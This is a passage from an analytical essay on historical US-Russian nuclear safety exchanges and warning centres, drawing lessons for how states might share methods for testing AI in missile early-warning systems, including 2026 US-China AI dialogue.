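The workshops gave the two governments time to negotiate a formal agreement, known as WSSX, which they signed on 16 December 1994. The U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement on the Exchange of Technical Information* (1994) allowed the parties to exchange only unclassified technical information. Either side could mark information as sensitive, and the other then had to restrict it to the people who needed it and keep it from third countries. A steering committee from the energy and defence ministries on both sides approved the programme by consensus. Each side normally paid its own costs, and a party that received information gave up any claim for damage it suffered by using it. The agreement ran for five years at a time.

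A related protocol of June 1996 covered science that would help both countries maintain their weapons without nuclear tests. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), topics had to be unclassified, have no direct application to warheads, and benefit both countries.

Olga Vorontsova, who worked at a Russian weapons institute, remembered that American and Russian specialists sorted information into what they could never exchange, what only they could see, and what anyone could know. The second category could be useful for AI. For example, a short report on a false alarm that has been fixed might be too sensitive to publish but safe to give to a dozen named testers.

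The exchange covered lightning protection, wildfires near nuclear sites, insider threats and emergency response. In 2000 scientists from the Livermore laboratory explained how they used a solvent to remove high explosive stuck to other warhead parts. A Russian specialist replied that the United States "has given us a gift". The programme came closest to sharing tests in an experiment with two systems for monitoring warheads in storage and transport. Sandia sent its system to a Russian institute and received the Russian one, and each side tested the other's. Because these systems monitored containers, they were much easier to share than anything inside a warhead or a warning centre.

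Both governments also limited the cooperation. Russian officials believed the United States had promised them fast computers, but the State and Commerce Departments prohibited the transfer, and the dispute strained relations for years. The authorities did not let Voznyuk's colleagues work with the Americans on computer models of dismantlement. When Arkady Brish, a Russian weapons designer, was preparing to lecture in the United States, his minister told him to explain broad approaches and leave out the details. Some Russian agencies resisted the agreement, and Nokes recalled that many US officials still regarded Russia as the enemy.

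WSSX lapsed in 2005. Participants on both sides largely agreed, in their accounts to Hecker, that the main reason was the programme's expansion after 2000, when it took on arms control, job creation and other subjects, brought in more laboratories, and came closer to secret matters. It was also strained because the United States paid for most of the work. After the lapse, American officials proposed new documents on liability and intellectual property, and the negotiations took time, during which there was no legal basis for new contracts. The last projects ended by 2009. Neither government has used the methods the programme developed for checking that warheads had been dismantled.

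Nobody measured whether the exchanges prevented an accident, so the evidence for their value is the judgement of participants who were proud of the work. The participants' account of the failure is more convincing, because Americans and Russians agreed on it and it reflected badly on each side's own country.

### A shared watch over the date change

WSSX dealt with warheads. The closest precedent for cooperating on AI in warning systems was a temporary centre in Colorado, where Russian and American officers watched for missile launches together at New Year 1999–2000.

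Many older computers stored the year as two digits and might read 00 as 1900. Engineers could not be sure how every warning computer would react. Screens might go blank or, in the worst case, show launches that were not happening. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, the United States was reasonably confident in its own warning system but less confident in Russia's.

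*False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) describes how the false alarm of November 1979 ended when US leaders looked at the raw satellite data. A Russian commander whose screens failed at midnight would want to make a similar check.

Russia broke off military contacts in spring 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, interrupting work on the Year 2000 date change. On 13 September, US Defense Secretary William Cohen and his Russian counterpart, Igor Sergeyev, signed an agreement to create the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability. Kozaryn (1999), in *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*, reported that the Americans would also tell the Russians about other events that might cause alarm, such as airspace violations. The joint watch began on 21 December.

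The centre was on the second floor of an office building just inside the gates of Peterson Air Force Base, near the main US warning centre but separate from it. The planned equipment included desks with computers, a large video display and a red telephone on a secure line to Russia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*. Reports put the number of Russian officers at 18, 19 or about 20. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two US military translators, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000).

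The centre had two ways of working:

1. If US sensors detected a launch anywhere in the world, NORAD would pass the data to the centre. The Russian and American officers would discuss it and tell Moscow over the secure line.
2. If a Russian warning system malfunctioned, officers in Russia could call their colleagues in Colorado and ask what the American data showed.

Moscow would have used the second route to check a false alarm. If a Russian screen had shown five missiles leaving North Dakota at one minute past midnight, the duty officer could have telephoned a Russian colleague who was looking at American data and learned that there were no launches. Moscow would have had its own officer's word for what the American data showed, which is more credible than an American general's reassurance.

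Russian officers at the centre saw data from US satellites and radars but had no part in checking the software behind them. Russia shared no warning data in return, so the Americans learned little about how well its satellites and radars worked. Neither side learned there how the other had tested its computers for the date change.

Politics could still have stopped the joint U.S.-Russian effort. The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* describes it as a rare success during disputes over Russia's war in Chechnya. The Pentagon also played down the danger the effort was meant to guard against. "We really do not worry about Russia," Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told The Washington Times (1999), referring to accidental launches and false reports.

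The date change passed without a false missile warning. A ground station that processed data from US reconnaissance satellites failed for several hours. It was not part of the warning system, but its failure showed that the concern about military computers was reasonable. The joint watch ended on 16 January.

One quiet night is little evidence of whether Moscow would have believed the centre during a real scare. The United States supplied all the data, so a Russian general who suspected a surprise attack would also have suspected the screens in Colorado. Russia could check the feed only against launches it already knew about. The press reported that US sensors had detected three short-range missiles that Russian forces fired into Chechnya over the New Year. If those launches appeared on the centre's screens, the Russian officers would have had good evidence that the feed was real.

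A similar centre could help with false alarms from AI. An officer could check with it whether missiles are in the air without knowing if the alarm came from a clock, a faulty chip or a classifier that mistook a cloud for a rocket. But the centre's check must not rely on the AI, or it could repeat the same error and appear to confirm the false alarm.

The centre is a weaker precedent for sharing test methods, because it dealt with the consequences of a software fault and left each side to find the fault in its own systems. The fault was also unusually easy to discuss. Engineers knew what it was and when it would occur, and they could test for it by setting the clock forward on a copy of the system. Every country's computers used dates, so a government revealed nothing by admitting that it was worried. No state has said that its nuclear warning system uses a learned model, and a state that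 joined an exchange on testing such models might suggest that it has one.

### The permanent centre that never opened

In June 2000 presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. This time both countries would supply data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) News* collects official descriptions of a near real-time, continuous flow of information from warning sensors. According to Cole (2000), in *Strategic Weapons*, neither side would say which sensor had produced a report, and either could degrade the data to protect its secrets. The centre would also let the two countries compare information about a third country's launch.

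These rules dealt with the secrecy problem, at least on paper. The recorded obstacles were taxes and liability. Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, explained in about 2001 that Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for converting a building on the outskirts of Moscow into the centre, according to a report reposted by Fox News (2015). He thought the centre could begin testing at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled these points within two months.

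The United States and Russia were still arguing over the legal terms of their Joint Data Exchange Center in 2008. A U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), records a day of talks in Moscow. The Americans had based their draft on a 2006 agreement about disposing of plutonium. The chief Russian lawyer, Alexander Bavykin, objected that the centre would contain no nuclear material and asked what damage the Americans had in mind. The Americans' examples included a drunken visitor wrecking the computers, an accident in the car park, and a design defect that made a terrorist attack on the building more harmful to its neighbours.

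By the end of the day the Russian lawyers had provisionally agreed that the two governments would not sue each other, and had accepted some protection for US government staff. They refused to extend that protection to American construction contractors, who they wanted covered by insurance and Russian law instead. Bavykin said his ministry could not justify corporate immunity to the Russian parliament. The tax clauses still had to go to the Russian finance ministry, which had sent nobody to the meeting.

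Russia and Georgia went to war six weeks later, and Russia's relations with Washington collapsed. Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised in 2009 to revive the project, but the centre never opened.

The eight-year delay over liability and tax suggests that neither leadership wanted the centre enough to overrule its lawyers. The lawyers clearly disagreed on these issues, and Bavykin said it was important to have the centre working soon, but the two governments had already settled harder questions of this kind for plutonium. Disputes over missile defence probably made the centre less attractive to both.

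The Colorado centre avoided these problems by using an existing office on an American base for a few weeks. An exchange of test documents would need no building, and the WSSX agreement covers liability for shared information in a single paragraph. But a neutral testing laboratory or a jointly built sealed computer would need premises, equipment and contractors, and could face the same delays.

### Reviewing one's own safeguards

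States can also share less, by reviewing their own systems and telling others how they did it. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, the US Congress ordered a fail-safe review, which looks for ways an accident, a false warning, a cyberattack or an unauthorised person could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon began the review in 2022. Its model was the commission led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, which examined US nuclear safeguards in the early 1990s. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, had campaigned for the new review and urged other nuclear-armed states to carry out their own.

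The US government has published little about what the 2022 review found, so rivals know that it took place but not whether it covered AI. Similarly, each side in 1971 knew only that the other had promised to maintain its own safeguards.

The proposals were still at an early stage in August 2026, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative published Williams's *Reducing Nuclear Risks*. Williams suggests that governments without nuclear weapons pay a non-governmental organisation to study what nuclear-armed states have made public about how they manage the risks of new technology. The results would help design a template for states to report voluntarily on their processes. The five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) would report first. Williams says all the options in the paper are subject to further review.

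The first study would probably yield far more information about the United States than about China or Russia. A template could still be useful if it included questions about whether a state's review had covered learned models and whether the old software still ran alongside the new.

### The conditions that recur

| Case | Common deadline | Subject | How the parties protected secrets | Earlier working relations | Result |
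|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded locks, 1971 | None | One device | Shared the idea, kept the design | Diplomats in arms control talks | The Soviet Union built its own locks |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Dates for two explosions | One measurement | Filtered the signal | Technical talks in Geneva | Both sides measured; the treaty entered into force in 1990 |
| Warhead safety exchanges, 1993–2005 | None, but dismantlement was urgent | Narrow until about 2000 | Unclassified information only | Began with the 1988 experiment | Ten years of work under WSSX, then a lapse |
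| Colorado centre, 1999–2000 | 1 January 2000 | One fault, for 27 days | Kept visitors away from the main warning centre | Military talks, interrupted and resumed | Ran as planned |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, from 2000 | None | Permanent exchange of launch data | Hid the source of the data | The Colorado centre | Never opened |

Five cases cannot prove which conditions matter, especially as all of them involve the same two countries. Still, the outcomes in the last two rows differed sharply, even though the subject and the governments were the same. One centre had a deadline that nobody could postpone and opened in 99 days, while the other, which had no deadline, was still a draft after eight years.

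AI has no such deadline, because each state will add it to its systems piece by piece and mostly in secret. Governments could set one by promising to exchange a first set of documents before a particular summit, but they can postpone the exchange, as they did with the data centre.

An exchange on a narrow subject is easier to arrange. "Safety of military AI" is as broad as the list of topics that weakened WSSX after 2000. Testing a launch classifier against sunlit cloud is about as narrow as the 1988 measurement, and an exchange could cover only that until it produced results.

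Unclassified methods for testing AI already exist in published US manuals and in open research on learned models. Russian specialists in the 1990s could also see they had something to gain, since Ilkaev thought the Americans were ahead in safety technology. Lev Ryabev, the deputy minister who backed the exchanges, thought cooperation that helped only one side would cause suspicion. China's developers are strong in AI and do not need American money, so an exchange with them would have to offer equal benefits from the start.

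The largest gap between the warhead exchanges and the US-Chinese dialogues on military AI is in working relations. The people who built the exchanges had handled equipment together on each other's test sites and had their governments' permission to talk. The dialogues bring together mostly scholars and former officials, whose work does not involve testing warning systems. The closest thing to a precedent between the two countries' weapons scientists is a 1990s programme on protecting nuclear materials, which collapsed in 1999 amid American accusations of Chinese espionage.

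## Would nuclear-armed states agree to share, and should they?

The earlier exchanges on nuclear safety lasted as long as both governments expected to gain from them. In an exchange on testing AI, each side would gain mainly from the other's improvement, because missiles that one country launches by mistake land in another.

### The case from self-interest

Suppose states A and B aim nuclear missiles at each other. In any year A has a 1% chance of a grave false alarm, meaning one that reaches its leaders as a possible attack, and B has a 3% chance. If the alarms are independent, the chance that at least one of the two states has one is

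1 − (0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.040, or about 4%.

These figures are invented, but they show which improvement helps most.

| Change | Chance of at least one in a year | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 70% |
| A halves its own rate | 3.5% | 65% |
| B halves its rate | 2.5% | 53% |

Halving B's rate would help A about three times as much as halving A's own rate. Even if A's help cut B's rate by only a sixth, from 3% to 2.5%, A would gain as much as it would by halving its own rate.

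The two governments could each join an exchange believing that the other needed it more. In 1999, US officials were fairly confident in their own warning system and less confident in Russia's, and Russian officials may well have thought the opposite.

The sum treats a false alarm in either state as equally dangerous to A. In practice the danger depends on whether the state would launch before incoming warheads explode. The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning, and outside analysts describe Russia's forces in similar terms. Su and colleagues report US claims, based partly on China's new missile silos, that China may be moving the same way. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, has said that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons land. A state that would wait for the first explosion has time to discover that an alarm was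 false. The United States therefore has more to gain from reliable Chinese warning systems if China stops waiting.

India and Pakistan have much less time. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting of May 2025 Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as a strong incentive for Pakistan to use more AI. Under a 2005 agreement, the two countries tell each other about ballistic missile tests, but it does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos.

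Sharing would add little if every state already tested its systems well. Horowitz argues that militaries want their systems to work, that modern militaries test them strictly, and that doubts about validating AI are a major reason the US military has been slow to adopt it. But a military that wants reliable systems may still not pay for the tests. The Pentagon's independent testing office, for example, has lost most of its staff since 2025.

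### Which improvements would a state want its rival to make?

A rival's warning system can improve by raising fewer false alarms, missing fewer attacks, or becoming harder to deceive. Whether a state welcomes each improvement depends on its own war plans.

| Improvement in B's system | If A would never strike first | If A wants the option of destroying B's nuclear forces first |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Welcome | Mostly welcome, but B's officers would also be quicker to believe a warning of A's attack |
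| Fewer missed attacks | Mostly welcome, because B has less reason to fear a surprise | Unwelcome, because B could launch before A's missiles arrive |
| Better resistance to deception | Welcome, because a hacker or third country could not easily provoke B | Unwelcome if A plans to blind or mislead B's sensors |

Even a peaceful state has reasons both for and against helping its rival miss fewer attacks. Horowitz expects states that are confident they could retaliate after an attack to take fewer risks with AI, so a rival that feels safe from surprise may be less tempted to automate its response. But Su and colleagues point out that launching on warning is workable only with a credible and highly effective early-warning system. Help with detection could therefore encourage the rival to adopt launch on warning, the posture in which its false alarms are most dangerous.

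A government can also want to keep the option of striking first without planning to use it. Researchers at Tsinghua University have written that China and Russia increasingly worry about US technology for tracking mobile missile launchers. If the United States offered to help with false alarms but refused to discuss missed attacks, Chinese officials might take the refusal as confirmation of that worry. The option may be less useful than planners hope, though. Horowitz notes that an attacker would have to track all the launchers at once, pass their positions to its own forces and hit them before they moved. If that is too hard to attempt, a state gives up little by helping its rival detect attacks better.

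Resistance to deception matters in conventional wars too. Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites in 2024 and 2025, and Su and colleagues suggest that Japan may seek ways to disrupt an adversary's radar and communications. Armed forces that plan such operations will be reluctant to help anyone build sensors that are hard to fool.

It is also difficult to help a rival reduce false alarms without helping it detect more launches. If state B's classifier catches 90% of launches and raises one false alarm a year, test methods shared by state A might help B's engineers build a better one. They could then set its alarm threshold to halve the false alarms and still catch 90% of launches, or to catch 95% with the same number of false alarms, and A couldn't see which they chose.

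The best way around this is to begin with testing practices unrelated to detection. NORAD's false alarm in November 1979 came from training data in a live system, and those in June 1980 came from a faulty chip in the equipment that sent messages. A state could share methods for keeping test data off live lines, or for checking that each message matches its source, and this would reduce a rival's false alarms without helping the rival detect missiles. Even a government that wants to keep a first-strike option could accept most of this sharing.

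### When fewer false alarms lead to more trust

Good test results may lead leaders to trust alarms more, which could raise the risk of war even if false alarms become rarer. Suppose state B has a 3% chance of a grave false alarm each year, and its leaders would launch in response to one in 100 such alarms. The yearly chance of a mistaken launch is 0.03%. Now suppose an exchange of testing practices halves the chance of a false alarm to 1.5%, but the test results make B's leaders trust alarms more, so they would launch in response to three in 100. The yearly chance of a mistaken launch rises by half, to 0.045%.

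Some extra trust would be justified, because when attacks are very rare, halving the false alarms roughly doubles the chance that an alarm is real. But if leaders became twice as likely to launch on an alarm in response, the improvement would not reduce the chance of a mistaken launch. The benefit of better warning therefore depends on leaders staying as cautious as they were before.

Experiments give some reason to worry that operators will trust automated aids too much. Horowitz cites work by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, missing events it failed to flag and following its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. The participants were not missile-warning crews, who train for years and know the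 stakes. But Horowitz also cites the US Patriot missile units that hit friendly aircraft in 2003, partly because of false confidence in a system for telling friend from foe.

This objection applies to every improvement in a warning system, including those a state makes alone and in secret, which refusing to share would not prevent. An exchange could even help if states shared the limits of their tests as well as the methods. For example, they might have to state in a test report that none of its scores covers a large attack.

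States can also keep their procedures the same when the software improves. Crews would still compare each alarm with raw satellite and radar data, and supervisors would still plant false labels in exercises to see who caught them. Horowitz suggests that a little too much doubt about a good algorithm might be a useful safeguard in missile warning. None of this fully answers the objection, because nobody can measure whether leaders have become more willing to launch.

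### Would sharing make AI in nuclear systems respectable?

A common standard could also make AI in nuclear command look normal. A government that wanted to install a questionable system could say the system had passed the international test, and critics at home would find it harder to object.

Some officials have a broader worry about making nuclear use seem legitimate, which has already affected an agreement. In 2023 the United States sought support for a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Su and colleagues report that the final version left out a sentence about keeping humans in control of nuclear use, after officials from states without nuclear weapons said in private meetings that it might make it seem legitimate for humans to decide to use nuclear weapons. These officials could object to a standard for testing nuclear warning software for much the same reason.

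Yet states without nuclear weapons have also pressed hard for protection against accidents. Austria and others warned in 2023 that AI could lead to nuclear use through error and rapid escalation. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of states promoting nuclear disarmament, has listed design flaws and biased data among the dangers. These governments would have to weigh the benefits of a standard against the approval it might imply.

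A standard could help by listing uses that no test result can justify, such as software that launches weapons by itself, and by stating that passing the tests does not mean any state approves of the system. It should also let testers conclude that a system is unfit for service, because a process that eventually passes every system would deserve the criticism.

### Empty exchanges and bad faith

A government could join an exchange but send only publicly available manuals, or describe tests it never ran, and then cite its participation when other states ask for more. Saltini and Pan make a similar criticism of promises of human control, which they call "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and rules back them up.

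Deception could do more damage. A state could share a test method it knows is weak, or take part mainly to learn what worries its rival. Sensitive details would help a state trying to learn about its rival, so states should limit what they share from the beginning.

The receiving state can guard against a bad method without trusting the sender. Its engineers can plant a known fault in a copy of their own classifier, see whether the method finds it, and discard the method if it doesn't.

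Sharing a testing method can improve the receiver's testing even when the two states are enemies. It can only weakly reassure the receiver about the sender's system, though, because the receiver has to trust the sender's claim that it uses the method itself.

*Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026), based on remarks at a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026, makes a related case for cooperating without trust, though it concerns military AI in general. Argüello, of the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, argues that nuclear cooperation often rested less on trust than on coinciding security interests. She recommends starting with non-sensitive practices, including exchanges on testing, incident reporting and the safe retirement of old systems. She also proposes that states review one another's national rules, as they have done in nuclear safety and security without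 necessarily revealing secrets.

Argüello writes that without some contact, states may not know what others are deploying, what has failed, or whether a failure was deliberate. Even an exchange with little substance gives testers on each side people to call. Whether that is worth the effort depends on whether governments build on the exchange or use it as an excuse to do no more.

### Would a ban be better?

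If nobody can test a warning classifier against a real attack, states could agree not to use one. Some proposals go in this direction. Members of the US Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to bar federal spending on launching nuclear weapons with an autonomous system. According to Horowitz, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain wants legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command and control.

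Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, such as uncrewed submarines that carry warheads. They consider it achievable soon because analysts think no such weapon is in service yet. The ban might have to cover every uncrewed vehicle capable of carrying nuclear weapons, since a state could otherwise claim that a nuclear-armed vehicle was conventional. Su and colleagues think blanket bans on AI capabilities are unlikely, because states want the advantages that AI may bring.

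A ban on AI in warning systems would be much harder to check than a ban on uncrewed submarines. A submarine takes years to build and other states may see it in port, whereas an engineer can install a classifier in an afternoon and it looks like any other software. States would also have to decide what counts as AI, since fixed rules have helped to identify launches for decades. A rule that averages ten satellite frames would presumably be allowed, but a small learned model that sets how many frames to average might not be.

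States can combine bans with tests. They could prohibit software from launching weapons and require strict tests for software that only labels heat sources. Even a state that banned learned classifiers would need good tests for its older software, which caused or passed on all the best-known false alarms. The case for a ban is strongest for software that is hardest to test, such as software that advises a leader whether to launch, because testers have no correct answer to compare its advice with.

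### What governments have said

Governments have spoken much more about human control than about testing, and very little about sharing tests. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. This covers warning as well as launch. But an officer in the loop can still rely on software that nobody has tested properly.

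The White House came closer to the subject in October 2024 with a national security memorandum that called for thorough safety testing of AI models, including rapid tests of whether a model could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. Those tests would assess what a model might help someone do, not whether a launch classifier works.

In a 2022 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to human control over decisions on nuclear use. When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in nuclear command in early 2025, the British Ministry of Defence replied that research on the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. It gave no details of any tests. The French defence ministry's ethics committee has asked for clear chains of responsibility whenever military systems use AI.

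Those three states and Pakistan also endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, which came out of a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul and calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. Pakistan has gone a little further in talks on autonomous weapons, where it proposed that each state should have an effective system for oversight and investigation. An exchange on testing could cover how states investigate failures, but Pakistan's proposal concerned conventional weapons.

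Official Indian documents mostly avoid the subject of AI and nuclear weapons. Retired Indian officers have discussed it more freely and called for human oversight, transparency and confidence-building measures. Su and colleagues find no clear official position from India, Israel, North Korea or Russia. India and Pakistan are also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its meetings leave them out.

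Russia is the most openly opposed to talks. It has argued that any discussion of frameworks for governing AI is premature because states lack a common understanding, although it has joined China in calling for multilateral talks on military AI. Some analysts suspect that Russia wants to avoid limits on weapons it hopes to build. This fits Horowitz's expectation that states will be more willing to take risks with AI if they feel militarily weaker or less sure they could retaliate.

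Russian officers are nevertheless cautious about the technology. Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was impractical for now, because his forces had not yet fully studied even the AI they were introducing for some routine tasks. Better test methods would be useful to a commander with that concern. Russia's stated objection is also easier to address for testing than for wider rules, because exchanging definitions and test procedures is one way to reach a common understanding. The war in Ukraine is probably a bigger obstacle to sharing than that objection.

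China committed itself to human control in the November 2024 understanding between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, who also stressed the need to consider the risks carefully. Chinese scholars have written about the reliability problem, including Lu Chuanying, formerly of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, who argued in January 2025 that if AI in facilities such as nuclear control systems is opaque, people could doubt its decisions in an emergency.

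### The UN resolutions of 2025

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than 100 states voted for it, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against. The resolution called for humans to keep control of such systems. A state could do this and still give the officers in control a badly tested classifier.

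The Assembly also adopted resolution 80/58, on military AI in general. Argüello notes that it applies international law to every stage of a system's life, including evaluation and testing. The resolution gives diplomats a basis for raising the subject, but it does not deal specifically with nuclear command.

Su and colleagues suggested that a UN body, such as the General Assembly's disarmament committee, begin a study and ask states which risks from AI in nuclear systems worry them most. Replies would be voluntary. A question about testing would be easy to add, and even short answers would be more than most nuclear-armed states have published on the subject. But the two governments with the largest arsenals may not reply, since they voted against a resolution on human control even though they support human control in other settings.

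### The US-China dialogue

The most promising opening in 2026 was between Washington and Beijing. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that officials had discussed AI during a round of trade consultations. Days later, after Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese version used "AI". The next exchange was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports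 that China called the dialogue an "important pathway".

Testing became part of the plans in November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, has the fullest account of the speech. Bessent was presumably talking about commercial models, since no government would release a missile-warning classifier to the public. Still, some methods for testing commercial language models would also suit decision-support software, and officials who had exchanged those methods would find it easier to bring up early-warning systems later.

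The incident channel is still vague. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will sit at each end of the channel. Both questions matter for nuclear warning. If the channel connects economic officials who answer within a day, it will be useless during a ten-minute missile alarm, though it could still be used the next week to explain that a software fault had put bombers on alert. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says he thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

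Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's account of the meeting also mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Nuclear warning would fit naturally in that plan, although Chinese officials seem to use the phrase for relations as a whole, including trade.

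The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It is also harder to interpret, because "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching the system on.

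By 21 November neither government appeared to have announced a formal session of the new dialogue or said that the incident channel was working. Other disputes could slow both. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and China objected. Trump's party also lost control of both houses of Congress that month. An exchange of unclassified test methods might not need a vote, but Congress can block cooperation with China by refusing to fund it, as it has largely done for NASA since 2011.

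Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could ask their defence ministries to join the dialogue and exchange the public parts of their test procedures. The United States has already published most of what it would exchange, so China would have to decide whether to publish anything comparable.
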